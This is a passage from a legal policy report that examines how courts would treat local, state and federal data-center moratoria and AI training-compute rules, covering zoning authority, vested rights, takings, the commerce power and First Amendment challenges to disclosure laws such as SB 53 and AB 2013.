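Following the developer is particularly useful when a model is trained at several sites. Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centers, and Microsoft announced in 2025 that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same training job. A moratorium in Georgia could block a new site near Atlanta but not one in Wisconsin, whereas SB 53 counts the operations at both. Lower thresholds would make either approach harder to enforce, since Koopmanschap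 and Barten found that hidden computing capacity is harder to detect in smaller facilities.

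## Defending a facility rule in court

A developer that cannot get a permit can sue, but the government usually has an advantage because courts have presumed zoning laws valid since *Euclid*. The developer has to show that the government lacked the power to adopt the rule, broke a required procedure or violated the developer's rights. The government needs a plausible reason to pause permits while it studies the question, but it doesn't have to prove that data centers will drain a river.

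The presumption is strongest for rules that apply to everyone. A city council legislates when it passes an ordinance, and courts often accept whatever evidence it had, as Legal 500 explains. A zoning board that refuses one company's permit acts more like a court, so judges check its decision against the record and can overturn a refusal based on speculation or neighbors' complaints. In November 2026, an Illinois judge dismissed Sangamon County's first data-center lawsuit before trial, citing the county board's authority over zoning, public health and building safety (Raju 2026, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*).

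Developers also find it hard to block a rule while their case is pending. To win a preliminary injunction, a developer must show, among other things, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which usually means harm that money could not later compensate for. A Missouri judge found no such harm from Springfield's moratorium, according to KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026). But companies linked to the same developer had won an injunction against Benton County's moratorium a month earlier.

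A short moratorium may also end before the court decides. The government can then argue that the case is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide. *Developer Says Data Center Campus Suit Isn't Moot* (Monterose, 2026) reports that a developer suing a Michigan city was fighting that argument in November. A claim for damages usually survives after the rule ends.

| Place | Measure | Main dispute | Position in early December 2026 |
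|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | One-year moratorium | The county's authority; taking of property | County rescinded it; developer dropped the suit for $100,000 in legal fees |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | One-year moratorium | Rights of a project under way | State judge ruled for the developer |
| Imperial County, California | Emergency moratorium | Evidence of an immediate threat | Court struck it down; county said it was working on another |
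| Nashville, Tennessee | Six-month pause on permits | Property rights; equal treatment | Federal judge dismissed the suit, partly with leave to amend; pause expired |
| Springfield, Missouri | Moratorium, likely to run through February | Legality; harm to the developer | Judge denied a preliminary injunction |

### Authority to impose a halt

A local government can impose a moratorium only if its state has given it the authority to do so. New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota expressly authorize local moratoria. Elsewhere a city may have to rely on its general zoning or police power, and state courts disagree about whether that is enough. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001) that the state's planning law did not let a township suspend development while it revised its zoning.

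In May 2026, Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt a data-center moratorium, by a vote of 3 to 2. RCM Hill, a company with rights to buy 800 acres there, sued in federal court for $100 million. According to The National Law Review's *Machines Fight Back* (2026), its best argument was that Texas counties have no police power of their own and that no state law let them halt development. Texas cities, by contrast, generally have zoning power.

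The commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium two weeks after adopting it. They replaced it with a checklist of information that developers must submit, such as a project's effects on traffic and infrastructure. County Judge Shane Brassell, the county's chief elected official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the checklist was on firmer legal ground. According to Mondaq, RCM Hill later dropped its suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, a thousandth of what it had demanded.

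The National Law Review says the county's quick retreat supports the developer's view of county power. But no court ruled on that view, and a county with a small budget might settle a $100 million claim even if it expected to win. The same article notes that the county's authority to impose the checklist is also uncertain.

Texas counties have some control even without a moratorium. In Hood County, two developers argued that their projects were automatically approved because officials missed a 30-day state deadline. A judge dismissed the case in July after the county argued that the filings were not the kind of "development plans" the deadline covered, according to KERA News' *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). The developers indicated they would appeal.

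A city can also have general authority over land but not over the subject of its rule. Eagan, Minnesota, placed a moratorium on large electrical service, and a developer sued in June, arguing that only the state's utility commission may regulate electricity demand. Legal 500 makes a similar point about the municipal authority that stopped offering water and sewer service to data centers. If the towns that created the authority could not impose a moratorium themselves, they probably could not give it that power.

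A state legislature rarely has this problem, and one that wants local halts to survive can pass a short statute authorizing them.

### Adoption and findings

Even a government with clear authority can lose if it adopts the rule the wrong way. It may have to give notice, hold a hearing and vote in an open meeting. Many courts also require it to change an existing rule by the same kind of legal act that created it. A county that regulates land by ordinance may therefore be unable to suspend those rules by resolution, which takes fewer procedural steps.

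These requirements protect opponents of data centers as well as developers. In April, after advocacy groups sued, Stokes County, North Carolina, voided its rezoning of land for a data center because it had not notified residents on time. The developer had to apply again, according to WHQR's *Stokes County voids data center rezoning after lawsuit* (2026).

Some statutes also require findings, which are written reasons for the measure. California lets a city or county adopt an emergency moratorium without the usual notice and hearing if four-fifths of its governing body agrees. The ordinance must include findings of a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. The moratorium lasts 45 days at first and can be extended to a total of two years.

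Imperial County used an emergency moratorium to stop what would be the state's largest data center. The developer argued that public opposition alone could not be an immediate threat. At a hearing in July, the judge pressed the county to identify the harm that justified the moratorium. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that the court struck it down in September for lack of evidence. The developer still could not start building because the project needed an environmental review.

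The county said only that it wanted time to study large data centers. That reason would probably satisfy the lenient rational basis test, but the emergency statute required more. To try again under that statute, the county would need evidence of particular dangers, such as an engineer's report that the water system could not supply the project. Alternatively, it could use the ordinary procedure, which is slower but does not require an emergency.

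North Carolina's moratorium statute is a useful checklist for drafters elsewhere. It requires most moratorium ordinances to state the problem, the alternatives officials considered, the permits affected, the end date and the reason for that date. They must also include a schedule of the work planned for the pause. Legal 500 expects courts to suspect that a moratorium is really a permanent ban if the government ignores its own schedule, though it calls the question uncharted.

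### Projects already under way

A developer with a vested right can finish a project under the old rules even if the government has since changed them. Some states grant this right only after the developer has obtained a building permit and done substantial construction, while others grant it from the day the developer files a complete application. The difference is especially important for data centers, because developers spend heavily on land, engineering and power agreements long before construction starts.

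Eco TIP West, a land company, planned a 750-megawatt data center, partly for cryptocurrency mining, on land already zoned for heavy industry in Chatham County, North Carolina. In October 2025 the company asked the county to confirm in writing that a data center was allowed "by right," meaning without a special permit. Duke Energy, the local utility, needed the confirmation by 5:30 p.m. on October 29, or Eco TIP West would lose its place in the queue for power.

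The county issued a document titled "Zoning Interpretation" that day. After the water utility confirmed that it could serve the site, the planning director wrote in a letter that the use was allowed by right. The county adopted its one-year moratorium in February 2026. The company alleges in its complaint that by then it had spent more than $11 million relying on this and earlier approvals.

One key question was whether the zoning document counted as a permit. Eco TIP argued that it did, and that it became final when nobody appealed within 30 days. A county could reply that such a document only describes current zoning and doesn't promise that the rules will stay the same. Eco TIP had other arguments too. The state's moratorium statute generally exempts projects on which a developer has spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on a valid approval. A separate "permit choice" law lets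 an applicant choose the old rules if they change before officials decide on the application.

In September a state judge exempted the project, which was already under way, from the moratorium (Beck 2026, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*). The judge did so even though Chatham County had avoided the most obvious mistakes. State law authorizes moratoria, the county set an end date, and its findings cited water, electricity, pollution, electronic waste and noise, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*.

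Forsyth County's attorney cited the ruling when he warned commissioners to set money aside for a lawsuit if they adopted a moratorium, and they voted 5 to 2 against one, according to WFAE's *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026). The commissioner who drafted the proposal answered that it would apply only to new projects. That limit avoids the main problem in Chatham. At least 50 North Carolina municipalities have adopted moratoria in recent months. Sanford and Lee County updated their permanent rules instead, citing a possible "legal quagmire," as Michaels and Chen (2026) reported.

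Nashville has had a similar dispute over a data center that DC BLOX wants to build next to the city's zoo. The city paused data-center permits for six months and adopted permanent rules in July that do not allow the project at that site. DC BLOX says it had already applied, and the city's zoning administrator agreed that the old rules governed the application. He had classified the building first as an office and then as a warehouse because the code had no category for data centers, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026).

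Courtney Johnston, a Nashville council member, objected that a developer could "draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right. On December 3 the city's Board of Zoning Appeals overturned the administrator's decision, according to NewsChannel 5's *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*. The project may still be able to proceed by other means.

A drafter can prevent much of this litigation by saying exactly which projects the rule exempts. The cutoff could be a complete application, a building permit or a finished foundation. Setting the cutoff at a later stage of development stops more projects, but it also affects more developers who have already spent money and have a reason to sue.

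### Due process and equal protection

The Constitution bars state and local governments from taking away property without due process of law. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* reports that developers across the country have brought federal due process claims against moratoria, saying that officials targeted them. A developer must first identify a legally protected property interest. Hoping to get a permit is not enough if officials have discretion to refuse it.

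Procedural due process, which concerns notice and hearings, gives developers little help against a general moratorium. The Supreme Court established in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that a legislature does not owe each affected person an individual hearing before passing a law. Substantive due process bars arbitrary government action, but under rational basis review, studying noise or grid capacity is usually reason enough for a pause.

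A law must also be clear enough for people to know whether it applies to them. Legal 500 warns that some local definitions are so broad that they include a small business's server room. S. 4214, the Sanders bill, does not define "at scale", so it is open to the same objection. A threshold in megawatts mostly avoids this problem if the bill explains how to measure them.

Under the equal protection clause, the government must have a rational reason for treating similar parties differently. A data center could compare itself with a factory that draws just as much power. The government could answer that it is receiving far more requests from data centers, and courts generally let a legislature deal with one part of a problem at a time. A company that says officials singled it out must identify a competitor in nearly the same position that they treated better.

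DC BLOX made both kinds of claim in federal court, where Judge Eli Richardson dismissed all nine of its claims in October. He could not tell which property interest the company was asserting. The company also said Nashville had treated another developer, RadiusDC, more favorably. The judge rejected the comparison because the moratorium covered zoning, grading and building permits but not trade permits, which cover work such as wiring and plumbing. He acknowledged that the company might feel it had gotten a "raw deal" but wrote that this did not create a federal case, according to NewsChannel 5's *Federal judge dismisses DC BLOX's lawsuit over proposed Nashville data center*.

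The judge let DC BLOX revise three of the claims. He left five others, which depended on Tennessee law, to the state courts. A federal judge was due on December 1 to hear the company's arguments against the dismissal.

Developers have done better with state land-use law than with these constitutional claims. Imperial County lost because it had not complied with a California statute, and Eco TIP built most of its case on North Carolina statutes. A local government should therefore check its state's zoning and moratorium laws before it considers the federal Constitution.

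### Exclusion of a lawful use

Some states limit a local government's power to ban a lawful type of business everywhere in its territory. In Michigan, a zoning ordinance generally may not exclude a land use with a demonstrated need in the area. Pennsylvania has a similar doctrine. Legal 500 says that a permanent local ban on data centers would "almost certainly be doomed," and that local governments have turned to moratoria for this reason.

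A New York town that banned data centers would have a reasonable chance of defending the ban in court. In *Gernatt Asphalt Products v. Town of Sardinia* (1996), the state's highest court let a town ban new mines. It held that the rule against exclusionary zoning, which is meant to stop towns from keeping people out, does not protect industrial uses.

Local governments usually avoid the legal problem of a ban by restricting data centers to certain places. Nashville's permanent rules limit the size of data centers and set minimum distances from schools, parks and zoos. But if those distances ruled out every suitable parcel in the city, a developer could argue that the rules amounted to a ban. A planning office can check this before the vote by mapping the land that would remain available.

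These doctrines limit local governments, not the state legislatures that give them their powers. A statewide ban would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can be a taking even if the owner keeps the land. If the rule permanently removes all economically beneficial use, it is usually a taking automatically, under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). For most other land-use rules, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

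- the rule's economic effect on the owner
- how far it interferes with the owner's "distinct investment-backed expectations"
- the character of the government's action, such as a physical invasion or a general program that benefits the public

In *Penn Central*, New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the owner could keep using the terminal as before.

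Developers can argue that a moratorium is automatically a taking because it removes all use of the land while it lasts. They would prefer that rule because it spares them the weighing of the *Penn Central* factors. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The Court held that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking, because the land regains its value when the halt ends, and that courts must apply the *Penn Central* factors instead.

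The economic loss from a one-year halt is usually modest. If a project is worth $100 million today and its owner discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a one-year delay lowers its value to about $91 million and a 32-month delay to about $78 million. Courts have upheld zoning that caused much larger losses. In *Euclid*, the owner said the new zoning cut the value of its land by about 75 percent.

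The developer can lose more if the pause takes away something it can't recover later, such as a place in the queue for electricity. Eco TIP did not bring a takings claim, but its case is an example. Duke expected to supply the site between 2028 and 2030. A moratorium ending in February 2027 might have delayed the opening only slightly if the company kept its place in the queue, but by much longer if it had to rejoin.

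The expectations factor depends on what the developer knew when it invested. DC BLOX paid about $23 million for its land. NewsChannel 5 reported that the company bought it before the city moved to halt data centers, but Focal News, citing property records, puts the purchase in July, after the six-month pause must have begun. If the July date is right, DC BLOX can hardly claim that it expected to build at once.

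In Texas, RCM Hill pleaded both an automatic taking and a *Penn Central* taking. The company had only a right to buy the land, which arguably made its case for a total loss stronger than an owner's, because a purchase right that expires during a halt does not regain its value afterward. The county could have answered that losing a business opportunity is not losing property. The settlement left that dispute undecided.

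Rescinding a moratorium limits the damages but does not erase them. The Supreme Court held in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987) that a government must pay for the period when a taking was in effect. Since *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), property owners have been able to bring these claims against local governments directly in federal court. A small county may worry more about the cost of defending such a case than about the risk of losing it.

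### How long a halt can last

*Tahoe-Sierra* set no maximum length for a moratorium, but the Court suggested that one lasting more than a year might deserve "special skepticism." Legal 500 gives 12 months as the usual limit of what courts consider reasonable, though this is a rule of thumb and state law may allow more. Cary, North Carolina, adopted an 18-month moratorium in August 2026, and California's emergency statute allows up to two years.

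Some cities have chosen much shorter periods. The Memphis city council rejected a one-year moratorium in October and passed a 135-day halt instead, according to CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium*. A short halt is easier to defend only if officials can finish their work before it ends. Nashville adopted its permanent zoning rules well before its six-month pause ended. Community groups wanted an extension to study enforcement and the dismantling of old data centers, according to NewsChannel 5's *Nashville data center moratorium ends as Metro Council advances new regulation*. With the main rules already in place, the city would have had a weaker case for extending the pause.

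### Executive Order 62

Nobody appears to have challenged New York's Executive Order 62 in court. Its exemption for complete applications would help the state defend it, because the exemption reduces the risk of a dispute like Chatham's. The reasons given in the order would also help. *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, in The National Law Review, reports that data centers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts from the state's grid as of May, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025. A challenger could show that such requests overstate future demand, but under rational basis review the state would need only a plausible concern about the grid.

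The main weakness of Governor Hochul's order is that she may have lacked the authority to issue it. The state has police power, but the legislature normally decides how to use it. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's smoking restrictions because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could argue that Hochul did the same when she chose a 50-megawatt threshold after the legislature had voted for 20 megawatts. The state could reply that she only told an agency how to handle permits over which it already had discretion, and that each permit requires an environmental review anyway. The state's argument seems somewhat stronger, but the legislature's bill would remove the doubt about her authority if she signed it.

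The missing end date is another risk. The pause lasts until an environmental study is finished, and that study must include public comment and cover subjects from air quality to disadvantaged communities, according to The National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. A takings claim would probably fail if the study takes the promised year, but developers would have a better case if it takes three, because the pause would then outlast the one in *Tahoe-Sierra*.

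A challenge to the order may already be too late. New York generally allows four months to challenge an administrative decision, and that period, counted from the date of the order, ended in mid-November. But a developer could argue that its own four months began the day the department set its application aside.

### A federal moratorium

Congress has no general police power, so it would have to base the Sanders bill on its power over interstate commerce. Under *United States v. Lopez* (1995), that power extends to economic activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.

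Data centers should meet this test easily. Their operators buy chips from other states and abroad, sell computing to customers across the country and use large amounts of electricity. A data center in Texas serves a national market even though the state's main grid is largely separate from those of other states. Under *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), Congress can also consider the combined effect of many sites, so a developer could not defeat the rule by showing that its own building has little effect.

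A challenger would answer that construction is a local matter. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), which upheld federal rules on how coal companies mine and restore land. The challenger could also cite *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which a majority of the justices concluded that the commerce power does not let Congress force people to buy health insurance. But S. 4214 would forbid a commercial activity rather than compel one.

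The sponsors' wish to slow AI would not take the bill outside the commerce power. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Court said that Congress's motive does not decide whether a regulation of commerce is valid. The bill would be harder to defend as applied to a university that runs AI models for its own research, though the combined effect of such sites on interstate commerce might be enough to justify covering them. A drafter could reduce the risk of losing such a case by limiting the bill to data centers "in or affecting interstate commerce."

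Congress must also regulate builders directly. The Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the Constitution bars Congress from commandeering state governments, so Congress cannot order a state agency or county zoning board to refuse permits. S. 4214 avoids this problem by prohibiting the construction directly.

The wording of S. 4214 may be a bigger legal problem than the limits of Congress's commerce power. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court said that Congress must use exceedingly clear language to change the balance between federal and state power over private property. A judge who followed that rule would probably read "at scale," "upgrading" and "otherwise connected sites" narrowly. The bill could then be constitutional but cover fewer projects than its sponsors intend.

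State vested-rights laws would not protect developers from a federal halt, because federal law overrides them. The constitutional ban on impairing contracts applies to the states, not Congress. Developers could still sue under the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process and compensation for takings. S. 4214 is more exposed to takings claims than most local moratoria, since it would stop half-built projects and has no end date. The government could argue that the halt is temporary because Congress can lift it, but the owner of an unfinished campus would not know when that might happen.

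A successful takings claim would probably not end the moratorium. Owners with large claims against the federal government sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and generally cannot suspend a law. Congress could therefore keep the moratorium in force, but taxpayers would have to compensate the owners who won. A clause letting half-built projects finish would lower that cost but allow more computing capacity to come into use.

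## Defending a training-compute rule in court

Developers who challenge a training-compute rule are more likely to argue that it violates their First Amendment right to free speech than those who challenge a facility rule, who usually argue about land and property. If a court agrees that a training-compute rule burdens speech, the government may have to justify the rule with evidence instead of just a plausible reason.

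A compute threshold can trigger a duty to disclose, a duty to get approval, or a cap on training, and courts would treat these differently.

| Rule | Example | Likely treatment under the First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Usually intermediate scrutiny for facts about the company's own models; possibly strict scrutiny for judgments about risk |
| Duty to get approval | A license to train or release a model (no current American law) | Rational basis if training is conduct; if it is speech, courts would demand procedural safeguards |
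| Cap on training | The interim pause in the Sanders and Casar bill | Rational basis if training is conduct; probably intermediate scrutiny if it is speech |

A disclosure requirement costs a developer the least money but raises the free-speech question most directly, because it forces the company to publish particular information. A cap on training compute could cost a developer billions of dollars, but to challenge it on free-speech grounds, the developer would first have to convince a court that training a model is speech.

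### The argument that training is speech

The case against a cap has three steps:

- A model's code, or the text it produces, is speech.
- Training is part of making that speech.
- A limit on training is therefore a limit on speech.

Developers have some support for the first step. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the federal export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court treated the program's source code as speech, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew its opinion, so the case is not binding.

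*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably does not protect a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. The paper compares a model to a skyscraper. The First Amendment does not protect the elevator shafts, even though architects and engineers use the building plans to communicate ideas.

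The argument from outputs is stronger. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, starts with the rights of readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the American reader, not the foreign publisher. By the same reasoning, people could have a right to read a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot has no rights. Mark and Scher reach a similar result by treating the model as a tool a person speaks through. However, in a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not ready to accept that a chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled.

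The second step is harder. Barthold compares a developer to a newspaper editor, because the developer chooses the training data, sets the model's objectives and designs its guardrails. The Supreme Court gave this comparison some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as editorial activity. But a compute rule does not interfere with the choice of data, and a developer that uses 2 × 10^26 operations instead of 9 × 10^25 is more like a newspaper buying a bigger printing press.

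Even so, the Supreme Court has protected newspapers from a tax on their supplies. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers owed anything, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid about two-thirds of the total. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Court struck down the tax because it treated the press differently from other businesses and because the exemption left a few large publishers to pay it. The Court did not find that the state meant to censor anyone.

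A challenger would compare chips to paper and ink. The comparison is awkward for the states because their laws also cover only a small group of developers, and even fewer meet the revenue test for the heavier duties.

### The reply that a compute rule regulates conduct

A model's training compute does not depend on the content of its output, so a state would argue that its rule regulates an industrial process without regard to content. Its best precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York officials sought to close an adult bookstore for a year because people were using it for prostitution. The owners objected that the closure would stop them from selling books. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because prostitution is not expression and the owners could sell the same books elsewhere.

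Challengers can use an exception in *Arcara*, under which the First Amendment still applies if a law about non-expressive conduct inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. The Court gave Minnesota's tax as an example. A lawsuit over a cap could therefore depend on whether judges see foundation models as expressive products, like newspapers, or as general-purpose machines that can also write.

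The states have a good answer for many of the risks they cite, because foundation models write software and operate computers, and the harms defined in the three statutes include cyberattacks and loss of control. The answer is weaker for biological weapons, where the danger may lie in the information a model gives its user. A drafter could also accidentally weaken the defense by using a model's ability to generate language to define which models are covered, as the European Commission's guidelines partly do. An American law written that way would look more like a law about publishers. The state definitions do not use that criterion.

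If a court found that a cap burdened speech, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, because the threshold does not depend on content. The usual test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. The government must show that the law furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. It upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, giving weight to Congress's concerns about national security. Congress could cite similar concerns to defend a federal cap.

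The government would still need evidence that the cap fits the danger. A challenger could argue that a cap would stop some weaker models and allow some stronger ones, citing GPT-5, which took less compute to train than the older GPT-4.5. The challenger could also propose a less restrictive measure, such as mandatory testing before release. The government could answer that some dangers, such as theft of the model's weights or loss of control over the model inside the company, can arise before release.

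Courts may hear some of these arguments before any legislature adopts a cap. In November 2026 a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The companies could argue in their defense that training is speech. But the groups are asking a judge to order the halt, so the case would not settle how much a court should defer to a legislature that adopts a cap.

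### Approval before training or release

If training or releasing a model is speech, a rule that makes the developer ask permission first is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher distinguish administrative prior restraints, such as licensing systems, from classic ones, such as bans on publishing research. They expect courts to accept a well-designed licensing system for AI models. Courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional, and Mark and Scher say the government can justify one only by showing a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A law that classified AI research as secret would have to meet that standard.

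The Supreme Court set out the main safeguards for licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that the board had to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that the exhibitor had to have prompt access to a court. A bill that requires approval for training should therefore give the agency a deadline, list the grounds for refusal and provide a fast appeal. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because this affects the developer's right to notice and a hearing.

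A rule that requires approval before training is probably easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that requires approval before release. An untrained model has produced no text, so the official can judge only the developer's plans, security and safeguards. Before release, the official would test the model's answers, which is closer to what Maryland's film board did. But the official has much less evidence of danger before training.

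### Facility rules aimed only at AI

A developer could use the same argument against a data-center moratorium that applies only to AI. New York's Executive Order 62 is fairly safe, because it covers large data centers whether they serve banks, streaming companies or AI developers, and its reasons are mostly environmental.

S. 4214, the Sanders moratorium bill, is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Its at-scale test could halt an AI data center and spare a similar building next door. A challenger could argue that this singles out a medium of expression, as Minnesota's tax did.

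The government could rely on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let a city keep adult theaters at least 1,000 feet from homes, schools, churches and parks. The city's rule applied only to theaters that showed certain films, but it aimed to limit their effects on the neighborhood, such as crime. The government could likewise justify a halt on AI data centers by citing their noise and power use. However, the rule in *Renton* left other land where the theaters could open, while S. 4214 would leave developers nowhere in the country to build. The bill's findings are also mostly about AI itself rather than its effects on neighbors. The government's best reply is that existing data centers could keep running, so the bill would limit the growth of AI output without ending it.

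A drafter could avoid much of this dispute by removing the at-scale test and relying on megawatts, water and noise. But the rule would then not cover slow training at small sites.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The best evidence on disclosure duties comes from a dispute over training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any system available to Californians. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the data's sources and size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

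xAI argued that AB 2013 violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and the Fifth by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. The Fifth Amendment property claim would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests for laws that compel companies to speak:

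- Strict scrutiny is the default, and laws rarely survive it.
- The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial," and most disclosure laws survive it.

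On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction in a ruling excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model's training included certain medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence its models' viewpoints, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that. The language about bias that xAI cited came from a labor federation that supported the bill.

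Bernal then chose *Central Hudson* over the more lenient *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win under *Central Hudson*, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that it would. Later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers, or that the law required more disclosure than necessary.

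xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent rulings on drug-price and climate disclosures, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted. AB 2013 remains in force against xAI in the meantime.

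The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, filed a brief supporting California in xAI's challenge to AB 2013. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling for xAI could nullify other transparency laws, including future ones.

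### What the recent rulings mean for SB 53 and the RAISE Act

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court by early December 2026, perhaps partly because several leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The rulings on other disclosure laws suggest which duties would be hardest to defend.

The drug-price ruling was probably the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). The court held that an Oregon law regulated commercial speech by requiring economic information about particular prescription drugs on the market. The climate ruling was *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, issued on November 9, 2026, nine days before the xAI hearing. A divided panel allowed some of California's climate disclosures and found others likely unconstitutional.

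California requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report the greenhouse gases they emit directly and those from the energy they buy. The Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to these duties and left them in force. It applied strict scrutiny to a duty to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other third parties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court reasoned that companies would have to collect that data from others or estimate it, so the figures might not be accurate enough to justify the requirement.

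The court also applied strict scrutiny to a separate law that required companies to report their financial risks from climate change. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains that the court did not consider these reports commercial speech because it saw them as subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue.

This reasoning would probably protect SB 53's requirement to publish a model's release date, languages and intended uses, which are facts about the company's own product. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report the number of training operations, but such a requirement should be just as safe. Reports of past safety incidents are also mostly factual. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge, because they involve predictions about rare events and the danger of AI has become a political issue.

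California could argue that each developer writes its own safety framework, whereas the climate-risk law made companies use a framework the state had chosen. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on topics such as hate speech and misinformation, but it suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. That suggestion helps California defend SB 53's duty to publish a framework. A challenger would answer that SB 53 goes further by making companies adopt a policy on risks the state has defined.

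A court may block a reporting requirement even if the reports would be confidential. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online companies assess the risks their products posed to children, even though the companies would have given the assessments to the attorney general on request rather than publish them. SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from internal use could raise the same problem.

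Ninth Circuit rulings bind federal courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, so a New York judge could uphold a duty under the RAISE Act even if the Ninth Circuit struck down its equivalent in SB 53, or the other way around.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, tie the disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Under a compute law, a state could ask which safety tests a developer ran and what the results were, rather than how likely a catastrophe is. Legislators should also put the factual duties in a separate section and specify that they survive if a court strikes down the rest. In the climate case, a lower court must now decide whether the third-party emissions rule is separable from the other two. If it isn't, California may lose all three.

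### xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law

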